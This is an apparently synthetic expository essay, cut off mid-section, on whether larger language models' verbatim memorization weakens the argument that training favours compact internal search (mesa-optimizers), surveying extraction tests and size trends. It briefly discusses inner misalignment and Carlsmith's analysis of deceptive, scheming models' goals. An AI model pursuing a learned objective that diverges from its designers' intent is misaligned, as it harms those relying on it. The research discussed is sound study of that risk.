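# Does Verbatim Memorization in Larger Language Models Count Against Strong Compression Pressure?

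## The claim that training favours compact search, and the argument from memorization

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training loss is a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the actual next token shrinks. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches of text many thousands of times.

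Developers lower a model's loss on the training text to get generalization, which is good prediction or performance on data that training did not include. But a network can also lower its loss by verbatim memorization, which means storing information in its weights that lets it reproduce a specific training passage word for word. Researchers call a passage extractable if the model reproduces it exactly after being given the text that preceded it in training. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, can produce the whole first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from a prompt of little more than the opening chapter heading.

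Larger models memorize more text verbatim, and they also generalize better. This combination seems hard to reconcile with an idea from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The idea is that training pushes large models toward compact ways of producing their behaviour, and that for many hard tasks the most compact way is to search for a good answer instead of storing one. A model that stores a novel in its weights does not look compact. Whether it is evidence against this pressure depends on what "compact" means and on what is supposed to create the pressure.

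### Description length, search and lookup

A model's policy is its complete rule for turning inputs into outputs. Compression pressure is any feature of training that favours a policy that takes less information to specify over an equally accurate one that takes more. The usual measure of that information is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a fixed code or programming language. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "ab" have a very short description, whereas a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the list itself.

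This measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. Theorists often dismiss that dependence because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), is not sure such constants are always harmless. The measure also ignores running time. The 2022 post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* points out that a program that finishes in a millisecond and one that runs until the end of the universe are equally simple on this measure if they are equally long. Carlsmith therefore separates "re-writing simplicity", the length of the code needed to write out the network's algorithm, from "parameter simplicity", roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. Gradient descent has a limited number of parameters to work with, though Carlsmith leaves open how to count the ones in use.

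Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so only weights that gradients keep renewing persist. It is neither of these measures, although people often treat it as a stand-in for both.

Search here means a process inside the model that generates candidate actions or answers, evaluates them against a criterion and picks one. This is close to how Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an "optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their optimizer is a system that searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on the system's internal procedure. A bottle cap, their example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably but doesn't optimize for anything. It is the product of a search by its human designer.

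The alternative to search is stored heuristics, many learned rules that each apply to particular situations and produce behaviour without comparing candidates. For example, one rule might supply "professional basketball player" when the name "Michael Jordan" appears, an example from the post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. The extreme case is lookup, which returns a stored answer for a recognized input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) stresses that calling a language model a lookup table is a claim about its algorithm, not its task. Correct test answers alone cannot show whether a model uses lookup, because it is often hard to know whether the test, or something very like it, was in the training data.

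Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Gradient descent, which does the searching during training, is the "base optimizer". They drew the distinction because of a safety concern. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for ways to reach red things would score perfectly, but among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to the wrong place. They called the problem of making the model's objective match the training objective the "inner alignment problem". It arises only if training produces models that search.

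### The compression argument

One reason Hubinger and colleagues give for expecting training to favour search starts from tasks where good performance requires a very complex policy. In chess, for example, a full table of the best move in every position would be enormous. They assume that training procedures are generally biased toward simpler learned algorithms, so, other things equal, training favours a compressed form of the policy. A search procedure is one such form. The weights need to contain only a way of finding the right move, rather than the move for each position, and a search that can work out the important features of its surroundings while running needs less information about them in advance.

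The paper gives the example of a learned algorithm that must output a path from the start of a maze to the finish, but is trained on only one maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn has a high description length, while a general procedure for solving any maze has a fairly low one. As a rough illustration (the paper gives no numbers), a route through 10,000 two-way junctions takes about 10,000 bits to write down, while a path-finding program of a few hundred characters takes a few thousand bits, however large the maze. A base optimizer that selects for short programs might therefore produce a model that solves all mazes, even after training on only one.

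The list of turns and the path-finder earn the same score in training, so the path-finder has an advantage only if training favours short descriptions. If the maze is short enough, even a strong preference for short descriptions would favour the list, because the list would be shorter than the path-finder.

Hubinger and colleagues say that a purely tabular model, which learns the output for every input independently, can never be a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer would be more plausible if the base optimizer looked for the shortest source code that solves the task. They found it "less clear" where ordinary neural network training falls between these extremes. They say compression should help most in tasks with a great variety of detail and common high-level structure, such as chess, Go and shogi. A classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to gain from compression, because noise has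 no structure for a shorter program to use.

The same paper contains a second argument for search, and it is easy to run the two together. Let an environment consist of N different instances, each needing its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend. Producing a model that can do x bits of search per instance costs f(x), and the rest goes into tuning, spread over all N instances. The power applied to each instance is then greatest at

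$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

An extra bit of search gives each instance one bit and takes away f′(x)/N bits of tuning, so more search helps as long as f′(x) is below N. More varied environments should lead to a higher x. The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The model includes no preference for short programs, so evidence that compression pressure is weak would not refute it.

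They also did not think that training always favours search. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, and a model that implements them does not need to search. They expected many models of 2019 to be networks of highly tuned heuristics, because far more computation went into training those models than into running them.

### Where the pressure could come from

The claim that training favours simple policies covers several mechanisms, and a fact about memorization might be evidence against one without bearing on another. Hubinger and colleagues list three such mechanisms in the version of the paper they posted on the Alignment Forum.

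**Limited capacity.** Capacity is the largest number of bits about its training data that a model of a given size can store. A model's size also strictly limits how complex a function it can represent, and training that selects on performance will "squeeze out" as much as it can within that limit. Capacity pressure is the compression pressure that arises because a model has too few parameters to store everything useful. Carlsmith finds a version of this argument the most compelling reason to expect simplicity, since an algorithm that uses fewer parameters frees the others for work that also lowers the loss. However, the savings can be tiny. Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1 percent of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the model. That estimate concerns the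 goals of a deceptive model, and a whole search procedure could require a quite different number of parameters, but it gives a sense of how little a large network may gain from a simpler algorithm.

Developers can add a training penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, or build in constraints such as sparse connections or weights shared between parts of the network. How much such penalties shorten a model's description is disputed. John Maxwell, commenting on a later post by Hubinger, noted that people use "simple" both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions. Maxwell argued that the usual penalty on squared weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while storing the weights at lower precision shortens the description without making the model smoother.

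Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even when nobody adds a penalty for complexity. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes why researchers began looking for implicit biases of this kind. Networks flexible enough to fit almost anything still generalized, so something in the architecture or the training process seemed to favour simple solutions.

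For large models, the claim that training favours compact search depends mostly on implicit bias, because capacity pressure ought to ease as parameters are added, at least if the training data does not grow to match. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), addressed this difficulty in *Inductive biases stick around*, asking why mesa-optimizers, which are compressed policies, should matter as models get larger. His answer relies on double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises near the size at which a model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again for still larger models. Past that size, all the models fit the training data perfectly. If the larger ones generalize better, Hubinger reasoned, they must be simpler in the sense that matters, whatever their parameter count.

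Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was unconvinced. Shah accepted that double descent happens in some settings but doubted that it happens in most realistic ones. Another commenter said that it disappears if developers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving. Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data perfectly, so behaviour past the point of perfect fit would hardly matter and capacity pressure would apply again. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much a model can hold compared with how much there is to learn, which can be measured.

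Hubinger and colleagues mention two considerations against the claim that training favours compact search. First, evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and this bottleneck forces the brain's design to be compressible. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so deep learning has no such "information funnel". Second, search leaves work until the model runs, so a penalty on running time would push training to do that work beforehand and store the results as heuristics. They hypothesize that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time disfavours them. They also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem is ever a mesa-optimizer. The main objection in *inner search processes are not compute efficient* is also that search takes too much computation.

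### The argument from memorization

The increase in memorization with model size looks like a direct test of the claim that training favours compact search. If training strongly favoured compact policies, a stored novel seems like the first thing it would remove. No named author appears to have published this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Larger language models store more of their training text verbatim than smaller ones do.
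2. Strong compression pressure would have prevented that storage, or removed it later in training.
3. These models generalize well anyway, so good performance does not require removing the stored text.
4. What holds for stored text holds for stored heuristics: if training leaves the one in place, it will leave the other in place too.

Therefore the pressure toward compact policies, and with it the pressure toward search, is weak.

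Several writers have come close to making the argument from memorization. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern remarks that the most successful networks memorize an enormous amount, and more as they get bigger and better, even though regularization methods such as weight decay supposedly work by making networks discard information. Gwern thinks ordinary training settles into the nearest good solution, an "assemblage of tricks" that works well on familiar data but misses the true underlying algorithm. Gwern proposes improving generalization with much larger networks, small datasets and heavy regularization, but does not discuss whether the networks perform search.

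*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from early 2026, comes closer to the conclusion with a different argument. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would be ruthless optimizers, but finds that they mostly are not. The author's explanation is that a language model resembles a lookup table of small computations, each only a limited number of steps deep, which the model can chain together. The argument relies on how models behave and on the network's limited depth, and does not use recited text as evidence.

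Commenters on the Alignment Forum version of *Risks from Learned Optimization* also discussed whether larger networks would still search. One suspected that even if a chess-playing network did something like a tree search, a large enough network trained the same way would not, because it could rely on a big bundle of heuristics instead. One of the paper's authors replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, still plays at about International Master level with its built-in search switched off, and suspected that the network does some searching internally even then. The author thought the network would have to search more to match the full system. Here too, nobody appealed to memorized text.

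Later studies have provided evidence for each premise. On the first, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) tested language models on well-known tables of data and found that larger models consistently memorize more. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took models from the Pythia family saved at different stages of training, continued the training with chosen sequences inserted, and checked which ones the models memorized. The models memorized a sequence only after it had recurred a fair number of times, so duplication in the training data matters as well as size. Models saved later in training memorized more readily, even when the sequences looked unlike the rest of the data.

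The second premise means something different for each source of pressure. For capacity, the relevant evidence is how many bits a model can hold and whether real training data exceeds that. Recent work counts memorized bits, and *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, a news summary of one such effort, reports that models with more parameters memorize more of them. For weight decay, the relevant evidence is whether stored passages fade once the text stops recurring. For description length in general, it is whether a more compact way of predicting the passage was ever available, given what Hubinger and colleagues say about noise. Conklin et al. (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, report that pre-training yields models close to a theoretical limit on how compactly a representation can keep the information needed to predict upcoming text. That finding seems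 hard to reconcile with a model reciting a novel, if both are evidence about the same pressure.

The third premise has support from Tirumala and colleagues (2022). According to *Too Big to Think* (2025), they found that large models can memorize substantial portions of their training data without the classical signs of overfitting, where performance on new data suffers. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more and less predictable languages at the training stage where the model has learned each one best. By two of the paper's three kinds of measure, the model has by then memorized nearly all the training strings from the less predictable language and a sizable share of those from the more predictable one. On this account, some memorization is unavoidable at optimal learning. If so, the stored text may be part of good performance,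 which is a stronger claim than the premise makes and could change what the premise supports.

Evidence on the fourth premise has to come from inside the models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* traced how language models do simple sums and found a sparse set of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers and outputs the corresponding answers. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a recited table nor a general algorithm. Researchers could also use Goodfire's method for locating and suppressing memorized content to see which other abilities are lost along with recitation. However, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* predicts that larger models will have more heuristics and more ways of combining them, and suggests that a network might use those same heuristics to carry out search or planning.

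## What counts as verbatim memorization, and how it grows with model size

Researchers measure memorization by prompting a model and comparing its output with the training text, because they cannot look up a passage in the model's weights. Whether some common kinds of text count as memorized depends on the test, and so does the measured growth with model size.

### Tests for memorized text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, introduced the definition of extractability that most later work uses. Text is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows a k-token prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, outputs the text exactly under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so a given prefix always leads to the same output. For example, if the training data contains "My phone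 number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

The definition doesn't fix the length of the prefix or the continuation. Carlini and colleagues required the model to produce 50 tokens, about 25 words, after prefixes of 50 to 450 tokens. Studies of the Pythia models usually use 32 tokens for each. A single wrong token counts as failure, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) questions whether such a strict rule gives a robust definition.

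Greedy decoding also follows only one path, and a model may well produce the exact passage on another. Probabilistic extraction measures the chance that the model outputs a passage s of T tokens after the prefix p when it samples each token from its own predictions:

$$\Pr(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t \mid p, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}).$$

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a 50-token passage as extractable if the model has at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it exactly. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the 50 correct tokens must have a geometric mean probability of about 0.87. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the greedy output of Llama 1 13B differs slightly from the book, so the passage fails the greedy test, yet the model would produce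 the exact text about one time in seven. Near-verbatim extraction adds up the chances of all outputs within a few token edits of the original. With up to five edits allowed, the total for this passage is at least 72 percent.

None of these tests shows by itself that the model stored anything, because a capable model will repeat any text pasted into the prompt, whether or not it was in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare a model's results on training text with its results on similar text from outside its training data. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model correctly continued 7.5 percent of the training passages for 10 tokens, but the false-positive rate on the later passages was 1.8 percent,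 so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorization. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from one passage that turned out to be in the training data. Short tests can therefore badly overstate memorization, a problem that 50-token tests largely avoid.

Counterfactual memorization gets at the same problem from the training side. Researchers train many models on different subsets D of the data and compare how accurately they predict a passage x when D includes it and when it does not:

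$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{D \ni x}\big[\text{accuracy of } f_D \text{ on } x\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D \not\ni x}\big[\text{accuracy of } f_D \text{ on } x\big],$$

where f_D is a model trained on D. A large difference means that the model needed to see x in order to predict it. This is arguably the cleanest definition, but Carlini and colleagues rejected it as impractical for large models, because it requires training hundreds or thousands of them.

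Schwarzschild and others proposed a further test in 2024, the adversarial compression ratio. They search for the shortest prompt of any wording that makes the model output a passage, and divide the passage's length by the prompt's. A ratio above one counts as memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that the test counts a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorized by Llama 2 13B, but also a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Despite its name, the ratio doesn't bear directly on compression pressure. It measures how short a prompt can be and still produce the passage, which doesn't show how many bits the passage takes up in the weights.

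### Four hard cases

The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, code and other text, contains price lists that climb in regular steps. If a model continues such a list correctly, the list is extractable under Carlini and colleagues' definition. But GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI did not train on the Pile, continues one of these lists just as well. The list's counterfactual score would be near zero, because a model trained without the list would still complete it. A comparison with unseen price lists would not indicate memorization either. But under the compression ratio, the list would probably count as memorized, because a prompt of a few prices can produce a long run of them.

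A single word repeated over and over is much the same case. Such text can also distort averages. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of Google models that fill in gaps in text, reproduced sequences with 138 to 158 copies in its training data more often than sequences with 159 to 196 copies. The group with fewer copies consisted mainly of blank space.

A software licence is harder to classify. GPT-Neo models of every size that Carlini and colleagues tested can continue the standard notice of the Apache License, and its wording is arbitrary enough that the models must have stored it. But the licence occurs thousands of times in the training data, so removing one copy would have almost no effect, and that copy's counterfactual score would be close to zero. To measure the licence's effect, a researcher would have to remove all the copies at once. The strict test can also miss licences.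 One fragment of the Apache notice occurs 5,526 times in the Pile, but the 6-billion-parameter model failed the test on that fragment because it added an extra comment marker. A near-verbatim test would count that output as a success.

If a model recites an unpredictable paragraph that it saw once, the paragraph should count as memorized under every test except perhaps the compression ratio. Such recitation seems uncommon, at least in models of that generation. Carlini and colleagues concluded that their models rarely memorize text that occurs only once. Even among the recited passages with just two or three copies, most were easy to complete. Several were code with a counting pattern, and another was a consulting firm's notice that began with unique text and ended with a stock statement about equal opportunity. So a passage can be rare as a whole even if the part the model has to produce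 is very common.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts extractable passages into categories that separate most of these cases. It uses 32-token prefixes and continuations from the Pile.

- **Recitation** is the reproduction of a passage with at least six copies in the training data, such as a licence, a Bible verse or the standard code of a web page.
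- **Reconstruction** is the completion of a simple template. The researchers include two templates, short repeating sequences and sequences of increasing numbers.
- **Recollection** is everything else, so it covers passages with few copies and no such template.

The threshold of six copies is based on a difference in perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. Among passages with few copies, the memorized ones have clearly lower perplexity than the others. This difference is largest at six copies and nearly disappears among highly duplicated passages.

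Reconstruction is hardly memorization in the sense that matters here. A model that has learned to count can continue a number sequence it never saw, and a rule for counting is compact. If most of the growth in extractable text came from reconstruction, the first premise of the argument from memorization would be false.

Recollection is a mixed category. Much of the recollected code follows patterns too complicated for the two templates, and much of the recollected prose is legal or liturgical text, which we would expect to recur. Prashanth and colleagues tested whether these passages were common strings tokenized in unusual ways, but the data did not support this. They conjecture that the model memorizes small differences between versions of a text, such as two translations of a religious work. Some of what they count as recollection may therefore be a common text plus a small stored difference.

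### The size trend in the GPT-Neo models

Carlini and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how memorization grows with model size. They used the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. A random sample of the Pile would contain very few heavily duplicated passages, so they deliberately included many. For each passage length from 50 to 500 tokens, they drew 1,000 passages from each duplication level, up to about 900 copies, for a total of roughly 500,000 passages.

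The share of passages that a model could complete rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.998 across the four models). Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points, which comes to about 32 points over the full 48-fold range of sizes.

These figures describe the sample, not the Pile as a whole. When the researchers drew passages uniformly at random, the 6-billion-parameter model completed the last 50 tokens in 7 percent of 1,000-token passages, compared with 4 percent for the 125-million-parameter model and 2 percent for GPT-2 XL. They estimated that at least 1 percent of the Pile is extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2 XL. Memorization increases with model size in both samples, but by only a few percentage points in the random one.

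Larger models also predict unseen text better, so they might complete more passages without having stored any more. To control for this, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, which is similar in size to GPT-Neo but was trained on a different collection of internet text. Larger GPT-2 models did not complete more of the Pile passages, as they should have if better prediction explained the trend. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the main sample, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent.

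GPT-2 is a good but imperfect control. Six percent may overestimate what prediction alone achieves, because some of GPT-2's successes are passages that probably occur in both its training data and the Pile, such as Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex. It may also be an underestimate, because GPT-2 learned from a different mix of text and could be worse at predicting the kinds of text in the Pile. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues avoid that difficulty by keeping the model fixed and changing the text. Their near-zero rate for unseen 50-token passages came from a model five times larger than the largest GPT-Neo, so prediction is unlikely to explain much of the trend at this length.

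Larger models memorize nearly all of what smaller ones do, and much more. In one comparison, the 125-million-parameter model memorized 4,812 passages, and the 6-billion-parameter model memorized all but 293 of those, plus 10,273 others. One of the 293 is a conference announcement whose text breaks off at "United Kingdo". The smallest model reproduces the error, while the two largest complete the word correctly.

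The length of the prefix matters about as much as the size of the model. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 percent of the passages in the main sample when given 50 tokens of context, and 65 percent when given 450. The weights were the same, so a low extraction rate may only mean that the prompt was too short. Some of the increase must come from better prediction, because GPT-2 also gets more accurate with longer prefixes. An extraction rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and researchers cannot convert it directly into an amount of stored information.

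Carlini and colleagues repeated the measurements on other model families and found the same trend, but the amount memorized varied widely. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5 percent of sequences that appeared 100 times in its training data, while a GPT-Neo model of nearly the same size memorized 53.6 percent. This comparison is loose because T5 fills in gaps rather than continuing a prefix. OPT models, which were trained on data that overlaps with the Pile, also memorized more as they grew, but the 66-billion-parameter model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. The researchers could not tell whether careful data preparation or the somewhat different data was responsible. Either way, how a model is trained can affect memorization more than a 500-fold difference in size.

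### Isolating the effect of size

The training data differed slightly between GPT-Neo models, so part of their trend could come from the data. EleutherAI's Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small Pythia models can be used to predict which sequences the 12-billion-parameter one will memorize. The 12-billion model memorized 95.6 percent of the sequences that the 70-million model memorized, but these were only 19.7 percent of all the sequences it memorized. Dividing the two percentages shows that the larger model, with 171 times as many parameters, memorized only about five times as many sequences. Size alone can therefore increase memorization, at least in this family.

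Biderman and colleagues also followed individual models through training. They tested the 12-billion-parameter model on the first 23 million training sequences right after it had seen them all, and again at the end of training. About 92 percent of the sequences extractable at the first test were still extractable at the end, but these made up only half of the sequences extractable by then. The model became able to recite the rest later, perhaps because copies or close variants came up again, or because it had become better at completing passages from partial traces.

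Larger Pythia models store more specific text, and a growing share of it is text with few copies. Prashanth and colleagues applied their categories to a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data and found that every category grew with model size. Recollection, which covers text with few copies, grew fastest, from 4.5 percent of the memorized sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3 percent in the 12-billion-parameter model. Reconstruction, which covers counting and repetition, barely grew, so it does not explain most of the increase. Recitation remained the majority at every size.

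Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, looked at how quickly models memorize during training. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and used a much looser definition. For them a model has memorized a position in the training text if its most probable next token there is the correct one. The share of memorized positions is then

$$M(f) = \frac{\text{positions where the top prediction of } f \text{ is correct}}{\text{all positions in the training text}}.$$

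Larger models needed fewer passes through a 103-million-token collection of Wikipedia articles to reach an M of 90 percent. This held at a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step), so it was not just a result of different training settings. The models also got nouns and numbers right sooner than verbs and adjectives. The researchers suggest that nouns and numbers help identify a particular passage, and found that memorization sped up when they put a unique number in front of each passage.

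Their result on overfitting bears on generalization. They recorded the first pass after which a model got worse at predicting held-out text, and measured M before that point. Larger models had generally memorized more of the training text by then, and they also forgot less. When a model went on to train on other data, its accuracy on a memorized batch fell only to a certain level, which was higher for larger models.

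However, a correct next token is much weaker evidence of storage than an exact 50-token continuation. A model that predicts all English text better will also score better on its training text, and M cannot separate this general improvement from memorization. The result shows that larger models fit the training text more closely before their generalization suffers, but not how much of the closer fit is verbatim memorization.

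In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. A random string has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by having stored it. The nth most common string appeared 1/n as often as the most common one. The researchers counted a string as memorized once the model predicted 90 percent of its bits. Larger models stored more strings, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters, and they memorized strings of a given frequency rank earlier in training.

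Part of the reason is that the models learn how to memorize. The number of presentations n that a string of rank k needed fell as

$$n_k \propto k^{-\alpha},$$

with α of about 0.7 for networks of 12 layers and 0.85 for networks of one layer. A string ranked ten times lower therefore needed only about a fifth as many presentations in the 12-layer networks. Lower-ranked strings tend to pass the threshold later, so each presentation must have been leaving a stronger trace by then. The exponent was the same for every size, but in larger models the improvement continued further down the ranks. When the researchers switched to a completely new set of strings partway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new strings after seeing them once.

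These networks are much smaller than language models, and real text is very different from random bits. But the experiment shows that larger models can memorize more, and faster, on data where better prediction cannot explain the difference.

### Newer models and whole books

Since 2022, developers have changed their training data a great deal and removed many more duplicates. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) checked whether the trend still held. They tested 20 models with up to 32 billion parameters, from six families with public training data, and sampled 300,000 sequences from each type of text. Within families, the share of memorized sequences still rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

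The differences between model families were much larger. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, memorized nearly 10 percent of its sequences. The rate for the first OLMo models was up to a hundred times lower. OLMo 3 is more capable than OLMo 2 but memorized a smaller share at the same size. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training set of about 6 trillion tokens. They think OLMo 3 still memorized more text in total, which is possible because its training set is larger.

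In several model families, most of the memorized text is code and other highly structured material. In Pythia 12B, 79 percent of it came from the code-sharing site GitHub. But the share of free prose rose with model size. In the OpenLLaMA family, for example, it rose from 22 percent at 3 billion parameters to 28 percent at 13 billion.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the 32-token prefix a model needs to complete a memorized sequence. Pythia and StarCoder often needed half or less. In most families, the required share fell as models grew to 7 billion parameters, hardly changed between 7 and 13 billion, and fell again at 32 billion. The researchers call this share a compression ratio and treat it as a sign of how firmly a sequence is memorized, which would mean that memorization does not strengthen steadily with model size. Like the adversarial ratio, it measures the length of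 the prompt, not how compactly the weights encode the sequence.

The strict test probably understates how fast memorization grows. On another sample of Wikipedia passages, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted 0.61 percent of the passages from OLMo 2 32B with the greedy verbatim test, 1.42 percent with the probabilistic one and 2.57 percent when they also allowed up to five edits. Rates on unseen passages stayed near zero. The gap between the greedy and probabilistic results was wider for larger models. For *The Great Gatsby*, they found 240 extractable sequences in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 535 in the 13-billion version and 4,324 in the 70-billion version. Many of the additional sequences differ from the book only in spelling, punctuation or spacing, so the training data may have included several editions.

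We can use the counts from these studies to compare growth in extractable text with growth in parameters. The tests and samples differ across rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Models and text | Increase in parameters | Increase in extractable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million to 6 billion, duplicated Pile text | 48-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Pythia, 70 million to 12 billion, the Pile | 171-fold | about 4.9-fold |
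| OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion, mixed training text | 32-fold | 2.5-fold |
| StarCoder, 1 to 7 billion, code | 7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion, *The Great Gatsby*, near-verbatim test | 10-fold | 18-fold |

In four of the five rows, the amount of extractable text grows with model size, but far more slowly, so larger models have less of it per parameter. The exception is a single famous novel, which is weak evidence about training text in general.

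*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a model's size from how accurately the model predicts the next token in widely circulated works. The method assumes that this accuracy depends mainly on size. That assumption would be risky for training text in general, given the hundredfold differences between families, but it is more plausible for works that nearly every training set contains many times.

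A single model can also memorize some books far more than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models with downloadable weights on many books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

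Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later used their matched comparison to test the same model on four books. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the training cutoff. They removed the newer book's quotations from older works, such as lines by Edgar Allan Poe, and took the highest probability the model gave to any remaining 50-token passage as the baseline. A passage in the older book counted as memorized only if its probability exceeded that baseline. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and only one passage of *Killer Instinct*.

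The thresholds were extremely low. The one for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 for each of the 50 tokens. The model gave no passage of the author's new prose a higher probability than that. But at a thousand attempts per second, it would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of producing a passage at this threshold once. Only 12.3 percent of the novel is extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts, which the researchers consider a realistic limit. They therefore propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it passes both the matched comparison and a limit on attempts. Much of the remaining memorized text seems to be only partly in the weights, where training left a clear trace of it, but one too weak for the model to recite it.

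### Size, data and training length

Strong evidence supports the premise that larger models store more text verbatim. The pattern holds in model families trained on different data and under several tests, and the Pythia models and the random strings show that size can produce it when the data stays the same. Developers, however, tend to train larger and newer models on more text, with different filtering, repetition and training lengths. The comparison of OLMo 2 with OLMo 3 shows that such changes can lower the rate of memorization while the model improves. The premise is therefore safest as a claim about models that share a training recipe, because newer and more capable models do not always reproduce a larger share of their training text.

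Most of these studies also test models after training has ended. If a finished model recites a licence, its weights still contain the text, but researchers can't tell why from the recitation alone. Training may have put no pressure on the model to discard the text, or the many copies in the training data may have kept restoring it despite such pressure. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the pressure, for example by training the same model with and without weight decay, and none of the size comparisons did that.

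Tirumala and colleagues support the premise that these models generalize well anyway, as does a small controlled comparison in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026). The paper trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions. The smaller model memorized less and also did worse on other tasks. Exact extraction from it was so rare that the researchers had to compare the models by how much their output overlapped with the original text. A model can therefore store text and still generalize well. But the larger model had more parameters for both, so the comparison cannot show whether the memorized text helped its general performance, harmed it slightly or made no difference. Testing that would require comparing models of equal size that had memorized different amounts.

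## How much a model can store, and whether it runs out of room

Whether a model is under capacity pressure depends on how much information its weights can hold. Extraction rates do not measure this, so researchers need to measure memorization in bits.

### Measuring memorization in bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures storage by how well a model compresses a passage. Any model that predicts text can also compress it through a method called arithmetic coding, which takes about −log₂ p bits to encode a token that the model gives probability p. That is one bit for a token with probability 1/2 and three bits for one with probability 1/8.

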